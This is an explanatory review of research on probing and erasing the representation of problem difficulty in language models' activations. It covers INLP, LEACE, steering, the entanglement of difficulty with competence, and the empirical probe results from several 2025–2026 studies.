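# Can problem difficulty be removed from a language model's representations without harming its competence?

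## What it means to find a difficulty direction and to remove it

A large language model processes a question as lists of numbers passed through a series of layers, and these numbers carry information about the question, including how hard it is. Researchers read this information with probes, which are small statistical models, usually linear, that predict a property of the question or the coming answer from the numbers. Many probes predict whether the answer will be correct, because a system could spend more computation when an error looks likely early on. But models mostly get easy problems right and hard ones wrong, so a probe can predict correctness well by detecting only that a problem is easy. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, reconstructed a published probe that predicts success from the opening of a solution. After four tokens, the probe scored 0.849 across different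 problems, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.496 between attempts at the same problem, where difficulty cannot vary. An obvious remedy is to remove difficulty from the internal numbers and look at what remains. Whether this can be done without making the model worse at solving problems is an open question, and much of the disagreement comes from what people mean by "difficulty" and "remove".

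### Activations, probes and directions

A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector of numbers for each. Every layer computes an update from that vector and the vectors of other tokens, then adds it to the vector. This running vector is called the residual stream, and its value for one token at one layer is called an activation. An activation has 768 entries in a small model such as Pythia-160M and several thousand in large ones. Because layers add to the stream rather than overwriting it, what layer 10 adds is still there at layer 20 unless a layer in between cancels it.

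A linear probe computes w·h + b, a weighted sum of the entries of an activation h plus a constant. To fit one for difficulty, a researcher runs the model on a few hundred problems with known difficulty labels, records the activations, and chooses w and b so that the results are as close as possible to the labels. The probe is judged by its score on problems that were not used to fit it. Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, did this on 60 models with 500 problems per dataset, fitting a separate probe for every layer and for each token position after the question ends.

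The weights w form a vector in activation space. Scaling w to length 1 gives a direction d, and the dot product h·d measures how far an activation h lies along d. Several such directions span a subspace.

Two different directions could be called the "difficulty direction". One is the probe's weight vector w, which predicts difficulty best. The other, s, is the direction in which activations shift on average as problems get harder, and its entries are the covariances of each coordinate with the difficulty label. For a probe fitted by least squares, w = C⁻¹s, where C is the covariance matrix of the activations. The two directions would be the same if all coordinates had equal variance and were uncorrelated. Real activations are far from meeting these conditions, so deleting w generally does not delete s.

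Practical choices can shift the direction further. Many people rescale each coordinate to equal variance before they fit a probe, then undo the rescaling afterwards. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, points out that undoing it gives extra weight to coordinates that barely vary, so the resulting direction can lie along an axis the representation hardly uses. Deleting such a direction changes little, whatever the model relies on. Jiang also insists that the probe and the edit act on the same vector, the residual stream right after a block. The standard tool for extracting hidden states from one model family returns a normalized vector as its last entry, and a probe fitted on that vector does not describe the stream that the edit changes.

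A linear probe also tests only whether information is linearly accessible. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026) states this limit for its own difficulty probes and adds that they do not test how a model uses the information during generation.

### Where the difficulty numbers come from

A probe needs a target, and difficulty has no natural unit. Most of the work here borrows one from item response theory, the statistics behind standardized tests. In its simplest form, the Rasch model, each solver has an ability, each problem has a difficulty, and

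P(correct) = sigmoid(ability − difficulty), where sigmoid(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

*RIDE* (2025) applies this formula to mathematics problems. A solver of ability 1 has a 0.73 chance of solving a problem of difficulty 0 and a 0.27 chance of solving one of difficulty 2. For a solver of ability 3, the chances are 0.95 and 0.73. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is one half. Abilities and difficulties are not observed directly. A fitting procedure finds the values that best explain a table of zeros and ones, with solvers as rows and problems as columns. These values are meaningful only relative to the solvers and problems in the table, because adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty would change no probability.

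A common extension gives each problem a second parameter, discrimination, which sets how steeply the chance of success rises with ability. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) uses this version with 24 language models as the test takers. With a discrimination of 2, the earlier solver of ability 1 would have chances of 0.88 and 0.12 instead of the Rasch model's 0.73 and 0.27.

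It makes a large difference whose answers the difficulty labels are based on. Lugoloobi and Russell use labels based on human performance for problems from the American Mathematics Competitions (AMC), but their labels for GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, come from a leaderboard of language models. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) also uses language models' results, to which it fits a Rasch model. The label can also be the success rate of the model under study, as in *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026).

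These labels are not interchangeable. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, probes on the same activations reached rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.87 with human difficulty but only 0.40 to 0.64 with the model's own success rate. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (2026) reports that labels from a population of models depend on which models are included. Such labels can also mislead about any single model. In the paper's examples, Qwen3-8B failed a problem with a population difficulty of only 0.125 (from √(x+2) = 2, find (x+2)²) but solved one with a difficulty of 0.75.

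The effect of removing difficulty also depends on which label defines it. Under the Rasch formula, the chance that a model of fixed ability solves a problem falls strictly as difficulty rises, so the problem's difficulty for that model and the model's chance of solving it each determine the other. Removing this kind of difficulty therefore removes the model's expected correctness, and a correctness probe should lose nearly all the information that varies between problems. Human difficulty labels can differ from the model's chance of success, so a correctness probe might keep some of that information after human-labeled difficulty is removed.

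### Deleting a direction

The simplest edit is projection. Given a unit direction d, replace each activation h by

h′ = h − (h·d)d.

The product h·d measures how far h extends along d, and the subtraction removes that component while leaving everything perpendicular to d unchanged. The old probe now returns the same number for every problem, so it can no longer detect difficulty. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) explains that a single projection is not enough to remove the information, because several directions can each capture part of the relation, and a new classifier trained on the edited vectors often finds another one.

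Their answer is iterative nullspace projection, or INLP. It runs as a loop:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property from the activations.
2. Project the activations so that the classifier's weights no longer pick anything up.
3. Train a new classifier on the projected activations, and project again.
4. Stop when no new classifier beats always guessing the most common label.

Ravfogel and colleagues designed INLP for categories such as gender, but they note that it is straightforward to extend to numeric labels, which difficulty scores usually are. They tested it on word vectors, using a linear classifier to separate male-biased from female-biased words. The classifier's accuracy fell from 100% to 49.3% after 35 rounds of the procedure. INLP therefore worked as intended against linear classifiers, but a small neural network with one hidden layer still reached 85.0% accuracy on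 the same edited vectors.

A drawback of INLP is that it can remove many directions. *LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) ran 20 rounds of INLP on BERT, an older language model with 768-entry activations, to remove part-of-speech information (18 categories). This deleted 360 dimensions, yet a classifier could still predict the tags better than always guessing the most common one. If the model then performs worse, it is hard to tell whether the cause is the loss of part-of-speech information or of other information in those 360 dimensions.

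LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, removes all linearly predictable information about a label in one step. Belrose and colleagues prove that no linear predictor can do better than a constant guess at a categorical label if and only if every category has the same mean activation, or equivalently, every coordinate of the activation has zero covariance with the label. The proof that equal means are sufficient is short. A linear predictor's average output over a category equals its output at the category's mean. If the loss is convex, as the usual ones are, replacing the outputs within a category with their average cannot increase the average loss. So if all the category means are equal, giving every input the same output does at least as well as the original predictor.

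The condition says what to remove, and LEACE picks the smallest edit that meets it, measured by average squared change. With a single label, the edit subtracts from each activation x the vector

s · (sᵀC⁻¹(x − m)) / (sᵀC⁻¹s),

where m is the mean activation and C and s are as before. The formula is less opaque than it looks. The term sᵀC⁻¹(x − m) is the output of the best least-squares difficulty probe, measured from its average. Multiplying by s and dividing by sᵀC⁻¹s turns that output into the shift in activations that goes with it. So LEACE subtracts whatever part of the activation a regression on the probe's own output would predict, and it leaves the rest. For one label, this takes out a single dimension.

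In a test on short biographies, Belrose and colleagues used their erasure method, LEACE, to remove gender from BERT's final-layer vectors. The edit lowered a profession classifier's accuracy from 79.3% to 77.3%, while gender classifiers fell to chance.

### What the guarantee leaves open

LEACE's exact guarantee covers any convex loss only when the labels are categorical. For a continuous label, such as a Rasch difficulty, Belrose and colleagues claim it only for squared error. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) observes that even with two categories and equal group means, some linear scores can still be informative under AUROC, the ranking measure behind Bulut's 0.849. Evaluating LEACE by ranking therefore tests a slightly different property from the one the theorem covers.

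LEACE's guarantee does not cover nonlinear probes. Suppose easy problems all sit at 0 on some axis, while half of the hard ones sit at −1 and half at +1. The two groups have the same mean, so the covariance between position and difficulty is zero and LEACE removes nothing, yet a rule based on distance from 0 separates them perfectly. Newer methods try to remove such nonlinear traces. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no edit can block every nonlinear probe without doing damage unless one knows in detail how the data arose.

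The theorem applies to true means and covariances, but researchers only have estimates. For INLP, Ravfogel and colleagues explicitly make the corresponding assumption that the training sample is large and drawn from the same distribution as the test data. Belrose and colleagues fitted their language-model erasers on about four million tokens, but a difficulty dataset may hold only 500 problems, fewer than the number of entries in a large model's activation. With so few examples, the covariances between the erased activations and the label can be exactly zero on the fitting sample but well away from zero on the next batch of problems.

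The guarantee also covers only the dataset as a whole, not its subsets. Ravfogel and colleagues give the example of biographies from many professions, where gender may still be readable among the nurses even if it is unreadable across the full set. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* makes the same distinction between global erasure and erasure within each stratum of the task. Similarly, an edit could hide difficulty across a mixed mathematics set but leave it readable within geometry.

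Finally, erasing difficulty at one layer doesn't guarantee that it stays erased at later layers. Later layers are nonlinear and may turn a trace that no linear probe could read into one that a linear probe can. They can also copy difficulty from tokens whose vectors weren't edited. Belrose and colleagues address this with concept scrubbing. They fit an eraser at the first layer, apply it, run the edited activations through to the next layer, fit a new eraser there, and repeat this through the last layer. Fitting all the erasers on the unedited model and applying them together may fail, because each edit changes the activations that the next eraser receives. During scrubbing, the activations in some models grew without bound at certain layers, and Belrose and colleagues had to blend LEACE with a more conservative projection to stop this.

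### A worked example in two coordinates

An example with two coordinates is enough to show that the methods differ. Let x1 and x2 each have mean 0 and variance 1, with a correlation of 0.5, and let difficulty equal x1. x2 represents something the model needs to solve the problem, and it tends to be somewhat higher on hard problems.

The best probe puts all its weight on the first coordinate, so its direction is (1, 0). Projecting that direction out leaves (0, x2). The original probe can no longer predict difficulty, but x2 still has a correlation of 0.5 with difficulty, so a refitted probe can use it. For example, a problem with activation (2, 1.5) has difficulty 2. After projection, its activation is (0, 1.5), and the refitted probe estimates its difficulty as 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75. This estimate is poor, but better than the constant guess of 0.

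INLP continues with a second probe, which points along (0, 1). Projecting out that direction deletes x2 as well, leaving no information about difficulty or anything else.

For LEACE, the covariances with difficulty are s = (1, 0.5), and C⁻¹s is (1, 0), which is also the probe direction. The formula therefore subtracts x1 · (1, 0.5), which leaves (0, x2 − 0.5x1). The new second coordinate has covariance 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 with difficulty. Its variance is 1 + 0.25 − 0.5 = 0.75, three quarters of the original. The sample problem moves to (0, 0.5).

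| Edit | What remains | Correlation of the second coordinate with difficulty | Variance left in the second coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (x1, x2) | 0.5 | 100% |
| Projection along the probe | (0, x2) | 0.5 | 100% |
| INLP, two rounds | (0, 0) | none left to correlate | 0% |
| LEACE | (0, x2 − 0.5x1) | 0 | 75% |

INLP looks worse here than it would in a real model, where two directions out of several thousand are a small loss. But in any model, each further round deletes a full direction to remove a partial correlation. An ordinary projection along s instead of w would also bring the covariance to zero in this example, but it would move the activations further than LEACE does, with an average squared distance of 1.4 compared with 1.25.

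No algorithm that linearly erases difficulty can keep the missing quarter of x2's variance, because that is the part difficulty predicts linearly. If the model needs that part, erasing difficulty harms the model, and the harm grows with the correlation between difficulty and x2. At a correlation of 0.9, LEACE would leave only 19% of x2's variance.

Jiang uses a more extreme case to show how a plain projection can mislead. The activation holds the same quantity twice, as (y, y), and the probe uses only the first copy. Projecting out the probe's direction leaves (0, y). If the rest of the network reads the first copy, task accuracy collapses even though the information is still present. If it reads the second copy, accuracy does not change, and an experimenter might wrongly conclude that the model never needed y. Neither result shows the effect of removing y, because a refitted probe could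 still recover it from the second copy.

### Steering is a different operation

Researchers also steer models with difficulty directions, which means adding a multiple of a direction to the activations while the model runs: h′ = h + αd. Lugoloobi and Russell try values of α from −3 to +3, where negative values push towards "easy".

Steering towards easy moves every problem by the same amount along the difficulty line, so it doesn't remove the differences between them. If two problems sit at −1 and +2, steering by −3 moves them to −4 and −1. They are still 3 apart and in the same order, so a probe that could tell them apart before still can. Projection would put both at 0. An improvement in accuracy under steering may show that the direction influences the model, but it doesn't show how the model would perform with no difficulty signal.

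Terminology varies across papers. *MidSteer* (2026) describes an "erasure mode" of steering that subtracts a component instead of adding a constant, and shows that this mode is a special case of LEACE when the activations have mean zero, equal variances and no correlations between coordinates. This agrees with the algebra above, since replacing C with the identity matrix turns the LEACE formula into ordinary projection along s. From here on, steering means adding a constant multiple of a direction, and ablation means deleting the component along a direction or subspace.

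### Entanglement, in three senses

People who doubt that difficulty can be removed cleanly tend to say that it is entangled with competence (how well the model solves held-out problems). *MANCE* (Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar, 2026) traces entanglement between concepts to correlation in the data and to superposition, the packing of many features into one space so that their directions overlap. The paper calls an erasure surgical when it spares the other concepts. "Entangled" has a sense corresponding to each of these two causes, and a third that concerns what the network computes. Distinguishing the three senses matters because they predict different outcomes for the same edit.

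Geometric entanglement means that directions overlap. Suppose an activation is D·d + K·c, where D is difficulty, K is a quantity the model needs that is uncorrelated with D, and the unit directions d and c have a dot product of 0.6. Projecting out d shortens the K·c term to 0.8 of its length, and a later layer that takes the dot product with c now gets only 0.64K. The model may make mistakes as a result, even though K is intact and a new readout could recover it. LEACE avoids the damage here by using the covariances to work out how much of the activation is due to D and subtracting exactly that, which leaves K·c unchanged. Overlap on its own is therefore mainly a problem for cruder edits, such as projecting out d.

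Statistical entanglement means that the quantities themselves correlate, as x1 and x2 did in the worked example, so choosing a better angle does not help. Ravfogel and colleagues trained classifiers to predict the sentiment of tweets, varied how strongly sentiment correlated with the author's dialect (African American English or Standard American English), and then erased dialect with INLP. When each sentiment class held the two dialects in equal shares, erasure lowered accuracy from 0.76 to 0.75. When the split was 80 to 20, accuracy fell from 0.84 to 0.67. Some of that 0.84 presumably came from using dialect as a shortcut, so the fall overstates the loss of real skill at judging sentiment. Difficulty correlates with success more or less by definition, so a drop in accuracy after removing it will be ambiguous in the same way.

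Difficulty and competence are functionally entangled when the model uses its representation of difficulty to solve problems. For example, a model might use its difficulty signal to set how many steps of working it writes. Removing the difficulty direction would then harm performance, because hard problems would get the same amount of working as easy ones. This would happen even if the direction were perpendicular to everything else and uncorrelated with every other quantity. Detecting this dependence requires editing the running model and measuring the effect, because inspecting the activations alone can't reveal it.

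Belrose and colleagues scrubbed part of speech from every layer of several language models and measured the error in predicting text, in bits per byte. For LLaMA 7B, the error rose from 0.69 to 1.73. Since nearly any edit does some harm, they also ran a random-subspace control, deleting the same number of randomly chosen directions, and the error stayed at 0.69. The model evidently depends on something that the part-of-speech edit removed.

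It is harder to say how much of that dependence concerns part of speech itself. An older erasure method aimed at the same property drove the error to 3.24, and Belrose and colleagues attribute the excess to collateral damage. LEACE causes less of this damage, but it also removes whatever correlates linearly with the label, and in ordinary text part of speech correlates with much of the information that helps predict the next word. Performance can therefore drop after erasure either because the model uses the property or because correlated information was removed with it. Erasing an equal number of random directions controls for neither the correlation nor the choice of label.

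## What language models encode about difficulty

Researchers agree that a language model's activations carry a readable signal of problem difficulty. Several groups have fitted linear probes that rank problems by difficulty from activations recorded before the model writes its answer, and the probes beat chance on every model these groups report. It is much less clear what the probes detect, and this changes with the choice of difficulty label. The content of the signal matters because erasure also removes whatever correlates with the label.

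### Probes on 60 models

Lugoloobi and Russell ran the widest survey, covering 60 models, mostly variants of Qwen and Llama, with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. They used problems from AMC, GSM8K and the programming contest site Codeforces. The difficulty labels come from other models for GSM8K and from human results for the other two. They trained each probe on 400 problems and tested it on the remaining 100, repeating this five times so that every problem was in the test set once. They scored the probes by Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when the probe puts the problems in exactly the same order as the labels and 0 when the two orders are unrelated.

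The best probes reached correlations of 0.88 on AMC, 0.81 on Codeforces and 0.58 on GSM8K, all on 70-billion-parameter Llama models. These figures are slightly optimistic because each is the highest score over all layers and token positions, and the position was chosen on the same problems used to compute the score. The effect seems small, at least for AMC. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Russell and two colleagues chose the layer on one group of AMC problems and tested on 2,975 others, and the correlations with human difficulty were still 0.83 or higher.

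Lugoloobi and Russell conclude from the gap between rank correlations of 0.88 and 0.58 that models encode difficulty for humans better than difficulty for other models. Their data don't quite support this, because the two results use different problem sets as well as different label sources. GSM8K's problems probably vary less in difficulty than competition problems do, and a narrower range lowers rank correlation. A fair comparison would need both kinds of label on the same problems.

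### Model size and training

To see whether larger models carry a clearer signal, Lugoloobi and Russell fitted the curve

1 − ρ = C · N^(−α),

where ρ is a model's best probe correlation, N its number of parameters and C a constant. The left side is the distance from a perfect score. If α is above zero, that distance shrinks as models grow, and taking logarithms of both sides turns the curve into a straight line with slope −α.

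For AMC, α is 0.045, so increasing the number of parameters tenfold multiplies the distance by 10^(−0.045), or 0.90. A model with a correlation of 0.82 has a distance of 0.18, so a model ten times its size should have a distance of 0.16 and a correlation of 0.84. Halving the distance would take a model about five million times as large. α is 0.066 for Codeforces and 0.020 for GSM8K.

The fit is also loose. On the logarithmic scale, size accounts for 40% of the variation between models on AMC (R-squared of 0.40) and only 12% on GSM8K. Lugoloobi and Russell call the AMC relationship strong, which overstates it. Qwen3-4B scores 0.871 on AMC and Qwen3-32B, from the same family, scores 0.852. Even the weakest model reaches 0.82, so there is little variation for size to explain on this problem set. These results don't settle whether the signal is harder to remove from a large model, which depends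 on what else the model encodes along the same directions.

Training for reasoning has no obvious effect on how readable difficulty is at the end of the prompt. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* found no advantage for reasoning models there. Lugoloobi and Russell followed a single model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, as they trained it on 8,890 problems from the MATH dataset. They used GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that here rewarded solutions with a correct final answer. Accuracy on 500 held-out problems rose from 64.7% to a peak of 76.2% at step 43 of 67. They saved the model after every step and fitted new probes to each copy. The AMC probes held steady or improved, mainly in the middle layers, but the GSM8K probes got worse by up to 50% in the early and middle layers.

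Probe scores and accuracy could both change over training without being related, so Lugoloobi and Russell subtracted a linear trend over training steps from each and compared the residuals. When the AMC probe scored above its trend, accuracy also tended to be above its trend (slope +6.66, p < 0.001). For the GSM8K probe, the relation was negative (slope −0.63, p = 0.022). They suggest that the human-difficulty representation may be functionally important for mathematical reasoning.

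One training run with one random seed is weak evidence for that reading. Consecutive copies of the model differ by a single update, so they are not the independent observations that the p-values assume. If accuracy and probe scores both rise quickly and then level off, subtracting a straight line from each leaves the same curve in both, which is enough to make the remainders correlate. Because each step used a new probe, the experiment can't show whether difficulty stayed in the same direction while the model improved.

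### An early and a late signal

In *A Shared Geometry of Difficulty in Multilingual Language Models*, Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2026) asked whether the signal depends on the language of the problem. They used GPT-5.1 to translate the AMC problems from English into 20 other languages, and fitted a probe for each of the 21 languages at every layer of four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They tested each probe on about 1,000 held-out problems, in its own language and in the 20 others. The human difficulty labels and the split between training and test problems were the same throughout.

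In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, probes near layer 30 did best on the language they were trained on, with an average correlation of 0.822. Probes near layer 16 did best on other languages, with 0.783. Layer 16 is the better compromise, because a probe from there loses only 0.014 on its training language, while a probe from layer 30 loses 0.177 when applied to another language. Civelli and colleagues infer that the model first forms an estimate of difficulty common to all languages and later converts it into a form specific to each.

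The late probes' correlation across languages is then still about 0.61. Civelli and colleagues called this transfer "poor" in their preprint and "weaker" in the version published in July 2026, and the later word fits the number better. The early and late signals may also be less separate than their names imply. Within one language, difficulty is almost equally readable at layers 16 and 30, so the layers seem to differ mainly in where difficulty lies in activation space, and much less in how much of it there is. The depths of the two signals also vary between models. In Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers, they peak near layers 9 and 14, both in the first half of the network.

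The choice of layer and language therefore matters for an ablation. An eraser fitted to English activations at layer 30 could leave difficulty partly readable in Italian, and it would act only after the layers in between had received the shared signal from layer 16. Civelli and colleagues did not perform such an edit and present their evidence as probing only.

### Attention heads that respond to difficulty

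In *Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models*, Lee, Yin and colleagues (2025) did intervene on the network, to look for the attention heads that write the difficulty signal. Attention heads are the parallel units in each layer that gather information from other tokens and add it to the residual stream. The researchers first trained a difficulty probe on final-layer activations for DeepMath, a set of mathematics problems with difficulty levels that they describe as human annotations. Then, for each head in the last layer, they set the output of all the other heads to zero and measured how far the remaining output lay along the probe's direction. A head counts as a hard-problem head if this value is higher for level 9 problems than for level 3 problems, and as an easy-problem head if it is lower.

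In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, they picked four easy-problem heads and four hard-problem heads. To make problems look harder, they multiplied the output of the easy-problem heads by 0.1 and that of the hard-problem heads by 2. To make problems look easier, they swapped the factors. For level 3 problems, the probe's average estimate was 2.7 without edits, 3.8 with the first edit and 1.6 with the second. For level 9 problems, the corresponding averages were 9.6, 10.2 and 7.1.

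These shifts were almost guaranteed, because Lee and colleagues chose heads whose output lies along the probe's direction, and the probe reads the same layer. To address this, they repeated the test with a second probe, trained on problems that had played no part in choosing the heads, and compared the result with edits to randomly chosen heads. In Qwen, the edit towards "easy" lowered the new probe's estimate by 0.135, while editing random heads lowered it by 0.370. The edit towards "hard", which should have raised the estimate, lowered it by 0.045. The effect was clearer in a sister model trained on the written reasoning of DeepSeek's R1, where the edit towards "easy" lowered the estimate by 0.653, against 0.073 for random heads. So in Qwen, where Lee and colleagues first located the heads, the controls don't support their claim that generic rescaling can't explain the effect.

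Besides the probe's estimate, Lee and colleagues measured how many tokens the models wrote. Editing the heads to make level 3 problems look harder shortened Qwen's answers from 809 tokens to 692, which they interpret as the model giving up early. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the corresponding edit lengthened answers by 267 tokens. So the heads affect the output, but differently in each model. The study reports accuracy only for unedited models, so it doesn't show whether competence survives a change in these heads. Lugoloobi and Russell did measure accuracy after an intervention, but they used steering.

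### What the direction contains

A probe trained to predict difficulty will use anything that correlates with it. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* includes a TF-IDF baseline, a regression on the words a problem contains that gives more weight to words few problems share. Its rank correlations with human difficulty on AMC were 0.72 to 0.74, not far below the 0.83 to 0.87 of the activation probes. The correlation for the number of words in the problem was only 0.15. Vocabulary therefore predicts much of the difficulty ordering, probably because it indicates the topic and type of problem.

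Lee and colleagues tested the overlap with other properties by computing partial correlations, which measure how well the probe still orders problems by difficulty after accounting for prompt length, topic and the model's uncertainty about its first output token. The correlation with difficulty fell from 0.846 to 0.100 for Qwen, from 0.866 to 0.427 for the R1-trained model and from 0.820 to 0.291 for Llama. Lee and colleagues stress that all three correlations stay positive. For Qwen, though, nearly all of the probe's information about the ordering is also contained in those three simpler quantities.

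Controlling for topic can remove real difficulty along with the confound. If problems on functional equations are harder than problems on fractions, topic is part of what makes a problem hard. The probe also seems to do more than recognize broad subjects. Lee and colleagues applied their DeepMath probes, without refitting them, to 500 problems from the MATH dataset, which has seven subjects such as algebra and geometry. The Qwen probe's correlation with difficulty was 0.467 over all problems and 0.492 on average within a subject. A probe that only distinguished subjects would have scored near zero within each one. The probe could still be relying on finer topics, and the drop from 0.846 on DeepMath to 0.467 on MATH suggests that part of the direction is specific to DeepMath, although MATH's five coarse difficulty levels also limit the correlation.

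Civelli and colleagues argue that difficulty can't be a by-product of surface features of the language, because their probes transfer between languages. This is a fair argument about particular words, but translation doesn't change a problem's topic or the length of its solution. A combinatorics problem is still a combinatorics problem in Swahili, so the shared signal at layer 16 could consist largely of these two properties.

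The difficulty that language models encode could plausibly be the number of steps a problem takes. In *Too long; didn't solve* (2026), models generally fail more often when the problem and its reference solution have more words, though the paper leaves open whether length itself matters or stands in for mathematical complexity. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), a predictor using only the depth of the required proof and the length of the prompt predicted which answers would be correct with an AUROC of 0.686, compared with 0.758 for a probe on the hidden states.

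In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied planning tasks, such as deciding whether a sequence of actions can reach a goal. Before fitting difficulty probes, they regressed the activations on properties of the formal problem description, like plan length and the number of actions, and subtracted the predictions. They then tested the probes on a type of task that was missing from the training data. A baseline that used only the task type had a mean squared error of 4.00. For Qwen3.5-27B, the probe's error was 2.72 on the original activations and 3.60 on the cleaned ones, so it kept less than a third of its advantage over the baseline. For the 9-billion-parameter model, the errors were 3.29 and 3.37, so the probe kept almost all of its advantage. After cleaning, the smaller model's probe therefore had the lower error, although Huang and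 colleagues write that the difficulty signal strengthens with model size.

Their study also casts doubt on the idea of a single difficulty direction. They fitted item response models with one to four kinds of ability to the results of several model families on 1,040 planning problems. The best balance of fit and simplicity came from two abilities, θ₁ and θ₂, each facing its own difficulty:

P(correct) = sigmoid(θ₁ − b₁) · sigmoid(θ₂ − b₂).

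Because the two probabilities multiply, strength in one ability doesn't make up for weakness in the other. A model whose ability is 2 above the difficulty on one dimension and 2 below it on the other succeeds with probability 0.88 × 0.12, or about 0.1, whereas adding the two margins would give 0.5. The first dimension concerns single actions and their immediate effects, and the second concerns which states are reachable. An edit that removed one average difficulty direction might leave much of both dimensions in place.

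As further evidence, Huang and colleagues report that the 50 neurons most selective for the first dimension don't overlap with the 50 most selective for the second. The two groups couldn't have overlapped, because the researchers assigned each neuron to whichever dimension it correlated with more.

Rarity in the training data is the candidate with the least evidence. *Four Quadrants of Difficulty* (2026), a taxonomy of difficulty measures, lists two proxies for it. They are how rare a text's words are in the training corpus and perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts the text. Neither Lugoloobi and Russell nor Lee and colleagues control for either proxy. The multilingual results are weak evidence against word rarity, because common English words can have rare counterparts in a language with little training text. They aren't evidence against the rarity of ideas, because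 an obscure theorem is rare in every language.

### Hard for people or hard for the model

The last candidate is the model's own chance of failing, which, unlike the others, is defined by the model's competence. Some papers conflate it with human difficulty. Civelli and colleagues say they study how difficult a task is according to the model itself, but their labels come from students' results. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* labels the same AMC problems separately for human difficulty and for the model's chance of failing. One model in the paper, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, has three settings for how long it reasons, so its competence changes while its weights stay fixed.

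| Reasoning setting | AMC problems solved (majority of five attempts) | Probe for human difficulty | Probe for own success rate | Word baseline for own success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 60% | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Medium | 78% | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| High | 84% | 0.83 | 0.40 | 0.25 |

The human-difficulty probe performs about equally well across the settings, while the model's own success becomes harder to predict as the model improves. Some of this decline may come from the labels. The success rates for gpt-oss-20b are based on five attempts per problem, so when a model solves most problems, many tie at five out of five, leaving few differences for a probe to rank. But noise can't explain the whole difference between the two labels. The Qwen2.5-Math models made 50 attempts per problem, and their success-rate probes still reached only 0.64, compared with 0.85 and 0.87 for human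 difficulty.

At every reasoning setting, the probe for the model's own success was better than the human labels at predicting which problems gpt-oss-20b would fail. As the reasoning setting rose, the correlation between that probe's estimates and human difficulty fell from about 0.65 to about 0.45. So the activations carry at least two partly separate quantities that papers call difficulty.

Whether the second quantity is specific to the model is harder to establish. *The LLM Already Knows* (2025) trained an estimator of how difficult problems are for a particular model, and found that it generalized to new datasets but did notably worse on other models' hidden states. This could mean that each model encodes an estimate of its own ability, but the same result would occur if every model encoded the same quantity along different directions. A probe that predicts success also may not detect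 anything about the attempt in progress. In a test whose design he fixed in advance, Bulut found that summaries of a model's internal dynamics added no detectable predictive value to a baseline that used only the problem's difficulty. A later search of points from 128 to 2,048 tokens into the solution found none that worked better. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* reports a contrary result from a small sample of 73 pairs of answers to 43 questions. Its probe gave the correct answer the higher score in 74% of pairs, compared with 52% for a baseline that used question features and output probabilities.

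As the Rasch formula implied, erasing the model's own chance of success erases its expected correctness. It may also harm competence. If some direction encodes whether the model has recognized the right technique, that direction predicts success, so the eraser will remove part of it. Erasing human difficulty would remove less of this information. In the two-coordinate example, when a quantity had correlation r with the erased label, LEACE left 1 − r² of its variance. If the rank correlations of 0.65 and 0.45 behave like ordinary correlations, erasing human difficulty would leave 58% of the variance in gpt-oss-20b's success estimate at the low reasoning setting and 80% at the high one.

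This arithmetic covers only statistical entanglement. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* also reports that gpt-oss-20b writes longer solutions to problems that people find hard, including problems well within its ability, and that this tendency is stronger at higher reasoning settings. If the model uses its representation of human difficulty to set that length, the entanglement is also functional, and the percentages above would understate the harm.

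## The case that difficulty can be removed without loss

A probe can easily read information from a network's activations even if no later layer uses it. If difficulty is like that, deleting it should not harm the model's competence. If gpt-oss-20b instead sets the length of its solutions by how hard a problem looks, it needs its difficulty signal. No paper defends the full claim that difficulty can be removed without loss. Several report results that give it some support, either for difficulty itself or for related properties such as whether an answer is correct.

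### Readable but unused

Later layers read the residual stream by multiplying it by weight matrices. Let d be a unit direction along which difficulty varies, and suppose that Wd = 0 for every such matrix W. Then

W(h − (h·d)d) = Wh − (h·d)Wd = Wh,

so deleting d leaves every later computation as it was, apart from a slight rescaling by normalization layers. A probe could still read difficulty along d, because its weights don't have to resemble any of the network's own.

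A difficulty signal could be a by-product of other features, even if no layer uses difficulty itself. The word baseline showed that a problem's vocabulary predicts much of its difficulty for people. A model has to represent words and topics to solve problems, and a probe can combine these features into a difficulty estimate that the network itself never computes.

Suppose difficulty is the sum of n uncorrelated features with equal variance. Deleting the sum would then take a little from each feature. Each has a correlation of 1/√n with the sum, so by the earlier formula LEACE leaves 1 − 1/n of its variance. With 100 features, each keeps 99%, and a layer that reads one of them would hardly be affected. A layer that reads the sum of 50 of them would lose half the variance in what it reads, and a layer that reads the full sum would lose all of it. The argument that difficulty can be removed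 without loss therefore holds only if no important layer combines the features in nearly the same way as the probe.

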